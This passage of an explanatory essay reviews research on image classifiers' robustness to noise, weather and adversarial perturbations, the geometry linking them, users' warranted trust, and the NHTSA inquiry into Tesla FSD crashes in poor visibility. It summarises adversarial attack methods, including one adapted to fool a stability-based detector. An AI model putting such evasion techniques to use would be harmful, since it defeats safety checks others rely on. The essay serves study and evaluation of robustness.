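On the first three, the best models and the best people performed about equally well. The models did much better on the other three, two of which cover most of the object. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at their weakest setting and 92% at their strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise some of these images from the background that remains visible. The models and the people tended to misclassify different images, which fits this explanation.

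These results are good evidence that the best models can handle some strange distortions that they probably never saw in training. They are much weaker evidence about fog or glare. Fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so it may hide a far-off pedestrian completely while leaving the road just ahead clear, and glare can erase part of an image. Relying on the background may also work poorly in practice, because a model that recognises a boat mainly from the water around it could miss a boat on a trailer.

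### Real weather and newer models

Yang and colleagues tested networks on images of real weather. The networks divide street scenes into regions such as road, car and person, and were scored by the overlap between the predicted and true regions. One network, DeepLabV3+, scored 78.6 out of 100 on ordinary street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. On ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in bad conditions, it scored 63.3 in fog, 49.2 in rain, 46.0 in snow and 13.3 at night. The two datasets show different places, so weather and darkness may not explain the whole gap.

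Newer models also have weaknesses that are hard to predict from how bad an image looks. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models with openly available weights under 49 kinds of image change, and reports its main results for nine of them. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, about 80% of the mild corruptions lowered a model's accuracy by one percentage point or less. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, but mild glass blur, which moves pixels short distances, lowered it by 8.1 points, more than strong glass blur did. The worst change, a strong form of resampling, lowered every model's accuracy by between 26 and 34 points.

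Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models' design is responsible. Most of these models cut an image into small square patches before processing it, and moving pixels around inside a patch may disrupt the patterns the models learned. The researchers do not test this explanation directly.

The choice of questions also affects how robust a model appears. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of academic questions. A small drop in accuracy under noise on MMMU-Pro may therefore mean that the model was barely using the image.

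### Training for noise

The most direct remedy is to train on noisy images, but early attempts worked only for the noise in the training set. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 study in which training on one kind of blur did not prepare networks for other kinds.

Later methods alter the training images in more varied ways, an approach called data augmentation. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each image and penalises the network if its predictions for different versions disagree. Mixup blends two training images and their labels. Yang and colleagues tested AugMix, Mixup and a modern training recipe, which combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation, on ResNet-50. They also tested their own method, Suppress and Diversify (S&D). Early in training, S&D compares the first layer's features on clean and corrupted copies of the same images. It keeps the weights behind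 the half of the features that change least, and replaces the other weights with flipped or rearranged copies of those it kept. Training then continues as usual.

To see whether the gains carry over to other noise, the comparison included ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten corruptions that are not in ImageNet-C. Lower mCE is better:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on the ten other corruptions |
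|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| Modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| S&D | 74.5% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| AugMix with S&D | 74.9% | 68.1% | 75.4% |

The gains from AugMix, Mixup and the modern recipe carried over fully from ImageNet-C to the other corruptions, though part of the recipe's gain reflects its higher clean accuracy. S&D lowered the mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on the other corruptions. Adding it to AugMix lowered the mCE by another 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but made results on the other corruptions slightly worse.

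The results for AugMix and Mixup on the ten other corruptions complicate an older explanation of why augmentation works. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that successful augmentations worked only because they resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. If that were the whole explanation, AugMix and Mixup should have helped less on the ten other corruptions, which come from the same study. But ten more synthetic corruptions are still a narrow sample of what could degrade a camera's images.

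### Repairing a trained network

AR2, the method of Zhang and colleagues, repairs an already trained network. It keeps a frozen copy of the original network and records which regions of each clean image that copy relies on. It then trains a second copy to rely on the same regions when the image is noisy, alternating this step with ordinary training on clean and noisy images. On ImageNet-C, AR2 lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.4% to 54.0%, compared with 64.1% for AugMix. AugMix's figure is much better here than in the table above, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable. On CIFAR-10-C, AR2 lowered a smaller network's mCE from 94.2% to 30.4%, while ordinary training on the noisy images lowered it only to 82.0%.

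These gains are large, but they do not measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. AR2 produces a separate network for each corruption, trains it on that corruption at middle severity, and tests it on the same corruption at all five severities, so the 54.0% is an average over 15 specialised networks. A camera system would have to recognise the type of corruption and then switch to the right network.

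Zhang and colleagues also tested each specialised network on the other 14 corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, the repair made results worse in only 7 of 210 cases, and many others improved substantially. On ImageNet-C, results worsened in about a third of cases, usually by less than one point. Repairing a network for one corruption therefore seldom does much harm to its performance on the others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for corruptions that engineers cannot reproduce during training.

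### Adapting while the network runs

Test-time adaptation changes a network while it is in use, based on incoming unlabeled images. Tent, a well-known method, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. In Yang and colleagues' tests at ImageNet-C's highest severity, Tent reached 37.3% accuracy, compared with 31.5% for a simpler method that only recalculates the averages the network uses to scale its internal values. The best of the eight methods reached only 42.2%.

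Adaptation can also do harm when the noise is slight. In *SysNoise*, switching to a different JPEG decoder lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 1 percentage point without the adaptation method Tent and by 4.8 points with it. The paper suggests that the change in the images was too small to justify altering the network.

Software mismatches have a simpler remedy, which is to pick a resizing method at random for each training step. When the study did this, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.4% across six methods, compared with 72.1% to 76.6% when it trained with one fixed method. The study drew its training methods from the ones it later tested, so this result does not show how the network would handle a new one. That may matter little in practice, because engineers can usually find out which software a product will use.

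### From synthetic noise to real weather

Engineers cannot list every kind of weather in advance, so they need to know whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real scenes. Yang and colleagues tested S&D on six networks for street scenes, using synthetic corruptions of Cityscapes and the real fog, night, rain and snow of ACDC. The average gain was about 4.1 points on the synthetic images but only 0.9 on the real ones. Results varied widely between networks. Mask2Former gained 6.3 points on synthetic noise and lost 0.2 in real conditions, while GCNet gained more than 3 points on both. An improvement on a synthetic benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a particular network will do better in real conditions.

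## How errors in random noise relate to adversarial errors

Ford and colleagues argue that errors in random noise and adversarial errors have a common cause, because both come from the same set of inputs that the network misclassifies. If random noise moves an image into that set even occasionally, the set probably comes very close to the clean image, so small adversarial perturbations should exist. This would explain adversarial examples without assuming that the boundaries between a network's classes have a strange shape.

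### The nearest error of a linear model

For a linear model, the error rate in Gaussian noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error. The boundary between two labels is flat, and the error set is everything on its far side, a shape called a half-space. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image in every direction at once, but only movement straight towards the boundary brings it closer to an error. The movement in that one direction is a random value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. An error occurs when this value exceeds the distance D to the boundary, so the error rate μ is

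μ = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a value from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) lies below t. Solving for the distance gives

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The inverse function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a position on the bell curve. It is negative for probabilities below one half, so D is positive if noise causes errors less than half the time.

Ford and colleagues work through a case with noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. A value from the standard bell curve falls below −2.33 about 1% of the time, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, from the clean image. This distance does not depend on the number of pixels, but the distance to a typical noisy image grows as about σ√n for an image of n numbers. With three numbers, a typical noisy image is 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. With the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, it is 5.54 away,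 about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

The noisy images lie close to the surface of a sphere around the clean image, and the flat boundary cuts a cap off it. On a three-dimensional globe, a cut that passes the centre at 4% of the radius removes about 48% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the same cut removes only 1%. A random movement in that many dimensions goes very little in any particular direction, so nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. Large noise can therefore be harmless almost every time even when there is an error very near the clean image.

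### How flat real networks are

A neural network's boundaries can curve, so the formula may not hold for it. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) showed that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to √n. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to networks whose boundaries are nearly flat. It measured flatness by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it. If the ball is large enough compared with the distance to the nearest error, an image has to move roughly √n times that distance in a random direction before its label changes.

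Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation, but only from m randomly selected directions. The perturbation then has to be about √(n/m) times as large as an unrestricted one, where n is the total number of directions. An attacker limited to 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times as large, which may still be too small to see. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the perturbations needed with 1% of the directions were on average 4% to 10% larger than this formula predicts. Later experiments in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) were consistent with this rule. The agreement suggests that the boundaries are nearly flat, but Fawzi and colleagues could not measure curvature directly in so many dimensions and instead inspected two-dimensional slices.

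Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on five networks. Of the three that classified CIFAR-10 images, one had ordinary training, one was trained on Gaussian noise and one had adversarial training. Of the two that classified ImageNet images, one had ordinary training and one was trained on noise. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ away. For most images, this prediction was close to the distance of the nearest error that projected gradient descent found. The search can miss closer errors, and it did not look beyond a distance of 1, so the comparison is least informative for the most robust images.

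The panda photograph shows both a success and a possible failure of the formula. At a noise level of 0.08, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "poodle". The formula therefore predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, fairly close to the 0.189 that the search found. But the nearest error with any label was only 0.024 away, an image that the network called "indri" (a kind of lemur). If the boundary with "indri" were also flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would lie beyond it, so either noise produced that label very often or this boundary is far from flat.

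Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, provide another check. They prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance ε, a random change drawn from a ball of radius δ crosses it with probability at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and random changes of up to ten times the adversarial distance, this limit is about one in ten million. The experiment tested 2,000 such changes on each successfully attacked image. In the median two-class CIFAR-10 problem, at least one of the 2,000 changes caused an error on 41% of the test images, far more than the limit allows. Curved boundaries could explain the difference, but so could a weak attack. If the nearest errors were about 40% closer than those the attack found, a flat boundary would produce errors at roughly the observed rate.

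### A bound for error sets of any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem of geometry, removes the assumption of flatness. Let μ again be the probability that a noisy copy of an image is an error, and suppose that it is below one half. Then, for an error set of any shape,

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The right-hand side is the half-space formula again, so no other shape with the same error rate gives a larger median distance than a half-space. When σ = 0.1 and the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Randomized smoothing uses the same geometry to certify predictions.

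But the inequality bounds the distance to an error from a typical noisy image, not from the clean one. Suppose a network correctly classifies everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and misclassifies everything farther away. At σ = 0.1, it misclassifies about 1% of noisy copies. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image is 5.71 away. Real networks probably do not have error sets like this, but ruling them out requires measurements like those in the previous section.

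A similar theorem covers clean data with a simple enough shape. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves that when clean points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any model's test error limits the average distance from a point to the nearest error. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and their structure may let a classifier exceed this limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats such results as a warning about geometry and concludes that they probably do not explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

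Ford and colleagues measured how close networks come to the isoperimetric limit by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searching for the nearest error to each copy. The median distances were already close to the maximum that the inequality allows for the networks' error rates. A network near this limit can become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. Even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), a median ℓ2 distance above 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. On ImageNet, changes with an ℓ2 size of 5 can still be almost invisible.

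### What training changes

If errors in noise and adversarial errors have a common cause, training against one should also reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both increased the noise level needed to cause a 1% error rate, as well as the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on the noise level, while adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network also departed most from the half-space prediction, because its nearest errors were farther away than its performance in noise implied. Better performance in noise therefore explains only some of the increase in distance.

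They also tested several published defences that had only hidden the gradient, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test could therefore have raised doubts about these defences without a new attack. However, measuring the error rate around a single image takes many samples. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) reports needing around 10,000 for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

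The noise test can also understate a network's robustness to adversarial errors. An adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary one, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise was only 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. It had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white, which removes small changes but breaks the near-linearity that the half-space formula depends on.

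Training on noise helped less in other experiments. Sutton and colleagues report that it did not significantly reduce vulnerability to attack on CIFAR-10 and greatly lowered accuracy. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, a network trained on ten common perturbations, including Gaussian noise, kept 96% of its clean accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with 81% for an ordinary network. Under a one-step attack using its own gradient, each network kept only 2%.

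The size of the attacks may explain much of this disagreement. The weakest attack in the last experiment changed each pixel by 0.5% of the brightness range, which gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.9 on a standard 224 by 224 colour image, about eight times the distance of 0.23 in the worked example. Noise training could push the nearest error several times farther away and still leave the network vulnerable to this attack.

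### Whether adversarial errors are a different kind of mistake

Adversarial errors usually look like obvious mistakes, whereas many ordinary test errors involve images that people also find hard. To study this difference using data with perfectly known labels, Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated small images of curves and trained a network to tell whether each curve crossed itself. They estimated how close an image was to the true boundary between the classes by changing the numbers that defined its curve until the true label switched.

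After training on 66 million images, the network was 98.75% accurate. Its remaining errors were mostly hard cases, with an estimated 53% of the misclassified images lying within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images. But an attack on the pixels with an ℓ2 size of 0.15 lowered accuracy to 12.86%, and the errors it caused were no closer to the true boundary than ordinary images. When the attack could change only the numbers that defined the curve, so that the result was always another genuine curve image, accuracy never fell below 94.8%.

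Kindermans and Staats conclude that most adversarial examples lie outside the set of images that the data source can produce. The network was not trained on such images, so it can mislabel even easy ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a correlation that fits this explanation. Among ImageNet models, those with higher robust accuracy assigned a lower-dimensional set of images to each class, which leaves less room for images unlike any real member of the class.

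These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial errors are just nearby ordinary test errors. They are consistent with the argument of Ford and colleagues, which starts from errors in noisy images that also lie outside the original data. Training the curve network on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly hard cases. This gain was far larger than noise training has achieved on photographs, but Kindermans and Staats had almost unlimited, perfectly labelled data, and they expect the method to need even more data as images get larger.

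For Gaussian noise, the common-cause claim is therefore a good approximation for many networks. A network's error rate in noise gives a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial error, and improving one often improves the other. The relation has exceptions, such as the MNIST network, and it does not explain why networks make so many errors in noise.

### Why fog and blur are different

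Ford and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
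| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast loss | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions except Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training and noise training both helped greatly with shot noise and glass blur, but they made results slightly worse for defocus and motion blur and much worse for fog. At the highest fog severity, the ordinary network, which had the least protection against attack, was 76.6% accurate, compared with 44.2% after adversarial training and 38.0% after noise training.

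The half-space formula works because Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, including the direction of the nearest error. It gives no reason to expect the same link between error rate and distance to the nearest error for fog or blur. Fog lowers contrast and adds a smooth bright layer, so it moves an image a long way in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. A network can therefore fail often in fog without having an error close to the clean image, and it can have a very close error that fog never reaches. Blur also changes an image in only some directions, because it mixes neighbouring pixels.

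Adversarial training may harm performance in fog for the same reason it helps against attacks. It teaches a network to ignore small differences between pixels, and fog makes the useful differences small. This explanation is plausible but speculative.

Experiments from 2019 on common perturbations found a similar pattern. Under blur, adversarial training raised the share of clean accuracy that a network kept from 78% to between 91% and 94%. Under reduced contrast, it lowered that share from 87% to between 73% and 78%. The average over ten perturbations stayed at about 85%. The paper concludes that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent, but the average was unchanged because large gains on some perturbations offset large losses on others.

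Recent work also finds little transfer of robustness between Gaussian noise and other natural changes. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), further training on blurred images hardly changed a network's accuracy on noisy ones, and vice versa. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) added random noise to a network's internal values, patterned on how those values vary when the input changes. Patterns from images with Gaussian noise protected against attacks about as well as patterns from adversarial images, but patterns from other natural changes gave less protection. Robustness to one natural change mostly failed to carry over to others, with limited exceptions among changes that add noise or alter brightness.

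## Why both failures are reasons to distrust a deployed network

Random noise and adversarial attacks often expose the same weaknesses in a network, while fog and blur may expose others. All of them are reasons for a user to be wary of relying on the network, because they make its accuracy in tests a less reliable guide to its accuracy in use, and users usually have no other basis for trusting it.

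### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust relative to a contract, meaning whatever a person relies on a system to do. For example, a contract might be to label road signs correctly or to warn the person when the camera cannot see. A person trusts a system with a contract if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk that it will not. The system is trustworthy if it can actually keep the contract. Since trust is an attitude of the person and trustworthiness is a property of the system, either can exist without the other.

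Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a scan classifier because its display looks professional. If someone put a worse classifier behind the same display, the doctor would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted even if the present classifier is excellent. If the doctor's trust comes instead from a record of correct diagnoses, it is warranted, because the doctor would soon trust a worse classifier less.

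A person who distrusts a system believes that it may fail and therefore declines to risk relying on it, which is different from having no opinion. Distrust is warranted if it results from the system's inability to keep the contract. Jacovi and colleagues regard warranted distrust as a good outcome, because a user who knows where a system fails can still use it for other things. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls the same goal calibration, meaning that a person's trust matches the system's capabilities.

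Huang and colleagues start from industrial practice instead. They say a user can trust a system if an authority has certified it and experts can explain any of its behaviour. This fits the causal definition only if the authority's approval depends on what the system can do. If a worse system would have passed the same checks, the approval does not warrant trust.

### From a test score to reliable use

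Few users can inspect a network's reasoning, so their trust rests on how it was tested. The user's inference runs roughly as follows:

1. The network labelled 95% of the test images correctly.
2. The images it meets in use come from the same source as the test images, and will continue to.
3. The share of correct labels measures what the user relies on.
4. The network will therefore be right about 95% of the time in use, and the user can rely on it.

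The second and third premises correspond to conditions that Jacovi and colleagues set for any evaluation that is meant to justify trust.

Natural noise breaks the second premise because the environment changes the source of the images. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested networks that sort images of colorectal tissue into nine classes. ResNet-18 labelled 90.7% of the clean test images correctly, but its probability of a correct label was 66.0% under random defocus blur and 40.2% under random motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but scored 40.7% under motion blur, so a hospital that chose it for its better test score would have gained almost no protection against blur from a moving microscope stage.

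In principle, engineers can repair this break by collecting blurred images, having experts label them and running the test again. The new score is valid for that kind and amount of blur.

An attacker breaks the second premise, and a new test set can't fix this. The attacker picks each input after the network is built, looking for ones it misclassifies, so there is no fixed source of attacked images to sample from. An error too rare to lower test accuracy can therefore occur on every input the attacker submits. If engineers add attacked images to the training set, the attacker can compute new ones for the retrained network.

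The third premise can fail even if average accuracy stays high. Suppose 5% of a car's images are foggy, and its network is 60% accurate in fog and 95% accurate in clear weather. Its overall accuracy is 93.25%, less than two percentage points below its accuracy in clear weather. But a passenger in fog depends on a network that misclassifies four images in ten.

### Confidence on wrong answers

These failures would matter less if users could detect them from the network's output. Most classifiers report a confidence with each label, computed by converting the class scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 and taking the largest. If confidence fell whenever noise caused errors, users could ignore predictions with low confidence.

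Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested the calibration of 14 networks for CIFAR-10. A well-calibrated network's average confidence matches its accuracy. On the four kinds of pixel noise in CIFAR-10-C, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. A network with that gap and an average confidence of 90% would be right only 52% of the time.

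Confidence could still be useful if it were lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Kalita and Singh measured this with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives 0.5. They found that the margin between the top two classes, which ranks predictions about as well as confidence does, had an AUROC of 0.921 on clean images and 0.753 under pixel noise, so it still carried some information under noise, but much less.

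The network's confidence became misleading under attack. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss after the label has switched, so the wrong class ends up with a very high score. At a budget of 8/255, a randomly chosen attacked image had higher confidence than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. A user who accepted only the most confident predictions would have accepted mostly attacked images.

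### When stability adds information

Another possible warning sign is a label that changes when the image is altered slightly. Kalita and Singh used six mild alterations, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of alterations that leave the label the same with how little the confidence changes.

A simple inequality limits what this check can add. Treat the class scores as a list of numbers, and let Δ be the change in that list when the image changes. The label can switch only if

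lead of the top class ≤ √2 × (ℓ2 size of Δ).

Suppose "panda" leads "gibbon" by 0.5, and a blur lowers "panda" by 0.2 and raises "gibbon" by 0.2. The change in scores, Δ, then has an ℓ2 size of about 0.28. Multiplying this by √2 gives 0.4, which is less than the lead, so the label stays "panda". Whether the label changes depends on how far the scores move and on the lead, which is already in the network's ordinary output. The check can add information only if the scores move differently for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same lead.

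On clean images, the size of the movement hardly separated right from wrong among predictions with similar leads (AUROC 0.515). The consistency score was worse than plain confidence on average in every family of networks. For standard convolutional networks whose main layers had been trained on ImageNet, it scored 0.819, against 0.876 for plain confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

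The check was useful where noise had corrupted the confidence itself. Under pixel noise, the consistency score beat the lead by 0.05 to 0.11, and a version that used only blur did better still, at 0.878 against 0.753. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if it changes the label, the noise probably produced that label. The table shows how well each score separated clean images from attacked ones, where a value below 0.5 means that attacked images looked more reliable:

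| Score | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency under six mild changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |

Neither gain is easy to use in a deployed system. Adding consistency to confidence raised the AUROC under pixel noise by 0.13 when the combined detector was trained on labelled examples of the same corruption, but by 0.002 when it was trained only on other families of corruption, such as blur and weather. To get the larger gain, a camera operator would have to know the type of noise in advance, and could then also train the network on it.

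The attack in the table did not take the check into account. Kalita and Singh also built one that did, by penalising instability, and at 4/255 it lowered the detection score from 0.81 to 0.09. But it changed the label on only 6% of images, compared with 98% for the plain attack. This attacker could usually fool either the classifier or the check, but seldom both. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger attacks of this kind, and many earlier defences that looked good failed against such attacks.

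A stable label can also be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, ResNet-18 kept its label under 91% of the mild changes but was only 63% accurate. Part of the reason was a distribution shift without any change to the pixels. Drusen, which are deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training scans and a quarter of the test scans. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other predictions.

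### Shared failures that people do not foresee

Human drivers make different mistakes at different moments, but cars with the same software run copies of one network, so they can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers independently has a 1% chance of misjudging a junction on a foggy morning. About 10 will misjudge it, and the number will almost never exceed 30. Now suppose 1,000 cars run the same network, and the light on one foggy morning in a hundred makes it fail. The average is still 10 errors per morning, but all 1,000 cars fail on one morning and none fail on the other 99. Real cars see the junction from different positions, so their failures would overlap less than this, but still far more than independent failures would.

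A backup network also helps less if it fails on the same inputs as the first. Two detectors that each miss 1% of obstacles will both miss the same obstacle in 0.01% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 1% of cases if they are copies of one detector given the same image. Adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks, so even a separately developed network with a different design is a weaker backup than it might seem.

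People cannot easily guard against these failures by watching for difficult images. In Kalita and Singh's tests, mild JPEG compression changed CIFAR-10 pictures about half as much as a slight brightening did, measured by ℓ2 norm, but it switched 21.7% of predicted labels, compared with 2.8% for the brightening. Faint Gaussian noise, equally strong in both cases, switched 1.8% of labels on one set of photographs and 21.9% on the retinal scans. To check that the mild changes left the objects recognisable, Kalita and Singh gave 420 images, most of them altered, to a vision-language model, which assigned the original class to every one. The check involved no people, but few people would expect a two-degree rotation or a 10% change in brightness to cause trouble.

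Users have little basis for predicting a network's errors, because these follow different patterns from human errors. For example, mild glass blur harmed vision-language models more than strong glass blur did. A user who sees a familiar object clearly tends to assume that the network does too, as they could reasonably assume of another person, who sees in much the same way.

### What people feel and what is justified

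A survey can measure whether people distrust a network, but not whether their distrust is warranted. They might be reacting to one dramatic news story about a reliable system, or they might have noticed a real weakness. Jacovi and colleagues add that questionnaires often fail to measure trust at all, because trust requires having something at stake, and a participant who sees the panda labelled "gibbon" on a screen does not.

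They propose a test based on their causal definition. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, secretly make the system better or worse, and measure again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. To apply the test to natural noise, researchers could blur the images the network receives while participants still see sharp ones. If participants relied on the network as much as before, their trust did not depend on how well it handled blur. Participants should not see the blur, since bad-looking images might make them rely on the network less whether or not it had become less accurate.

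Experiments cited by Jacovi and colleagues give reason to doubt that users will work out for themselves when to stop relying on a network in fog. In one, even data scientists who understood some of the mathematics developed unwarranted trust in models. In another, an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy. These studies concern explanations and displays, so they are only indirect evidence about noise, and Jacovi and colleagues describe research on unwarranted trust as underdeveloped.

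### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating a possible case of this since October 2024, involving crashes of Tesla cars that were using Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, so FSD detects the road ahead only through cameras.

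NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In June 2024, Tesla had begun work on a better detector of poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA also believes limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

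Poor visibility is only an alleged factor in these crashes, and NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA therefore accepts that glare and fog can degrade a camera system, and is asking whether the system detected this in time. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the contract in question is the warning. NHTSA also notes in the letter that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. If so, they were trusting the system, without any warning, in conditions where it did not deserve trust.

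The investigation is now at a second stage, an engineering analysis, which Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters describe as a required step before NHTSA can seek a recall. NHTSA (2026) opened this analysis of 3.2 million vehicles in March to assess whether FSD can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time to respond. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to finish answering eight questions, including one on the details of each crash. As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears to have announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

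### Easier attacks, human error and safety records

Critics of research on adversarial perturbations point out that real attackers have easier methods. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover or steal the sign without computing a perturbation. The objection is largely right for such cases, and it is a good reason to think that adversarial perturbations will cause few road accidents.

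The objection that an attacker could simply make crude changes is much weaker where the attacker supplies the input and such changes would be noticed or would defeat the purpose. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter can't cover it up, because viewers still need to recognise it. An ordinary computer can calculate adversarial noise quickly, and software can repeat the calculation for thousands of pictures. How much to distrust a network therefore depends on who controls the input and what they would gain. Even when there is no attacker, adversarial errors show that the network does not follow the rule its users probably assume.

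People also make mistakes in fog, and in tests on the LAION-C benchmark, the best vision models outperformed people by a wide margin on some artificial distortions. It would therefore be false to claim that networks generally see worse than people in bad conditions. But a driver in fog can usually tell that visibility is poor and slow down, and NHTSA alleges that FSD failed at this step. For a supervised system, the fair comparison is also between a person driving alone and one who has handed most of the watching to a machine and may be looking away when the cameras fail.

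The objection from average safety records is stronger. If a fleet crashes less often per mile than human drivers across all weather, a regulator has a strong reason to allow it, even if someone can construct images that fool it. Jacovi and colleagues consider data from actual use the most representative evidence of a system's general behavior, apart from changes in conditions over time. For a decision about the whole fleet, a good record should outweigh a poor score on a synthetic benchmark.

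But a safety record is itself a test score, and the user makes the same inference from it. The record applies to the mix of weather, roads and software that produced it. A million miles of driving may include only 10,000 in dense fog. If the cars had no crash in those miles, and the risk was the same in each, the crash rate in fog could still be as high as about one per 3,300 miles, at 95% confidence. A record is also weak evidence of safety against attackers who have not yet tried, because they would choose inputs that the record does not contain.

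The Tesla case has the opposite gap, since we know there were nine crashes but not the crash rate. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would give an average rate. Calculating the rate in fog or glare would also require an estimate of how many of those miles the cars drove in such conditions. Until then, the nine crashes are good evidence that the failure can happen, but they only weakly indicate how often it does.

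### Errors and attacks in EU law

European law treats the two kinds of failure separately. The EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, as Jacovi and colleagues summarise them, already listed resilience to attack separately from accuracy and reliability. The EU AI Act of 2024 makes a similar division binding for high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and law enforcement. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime.

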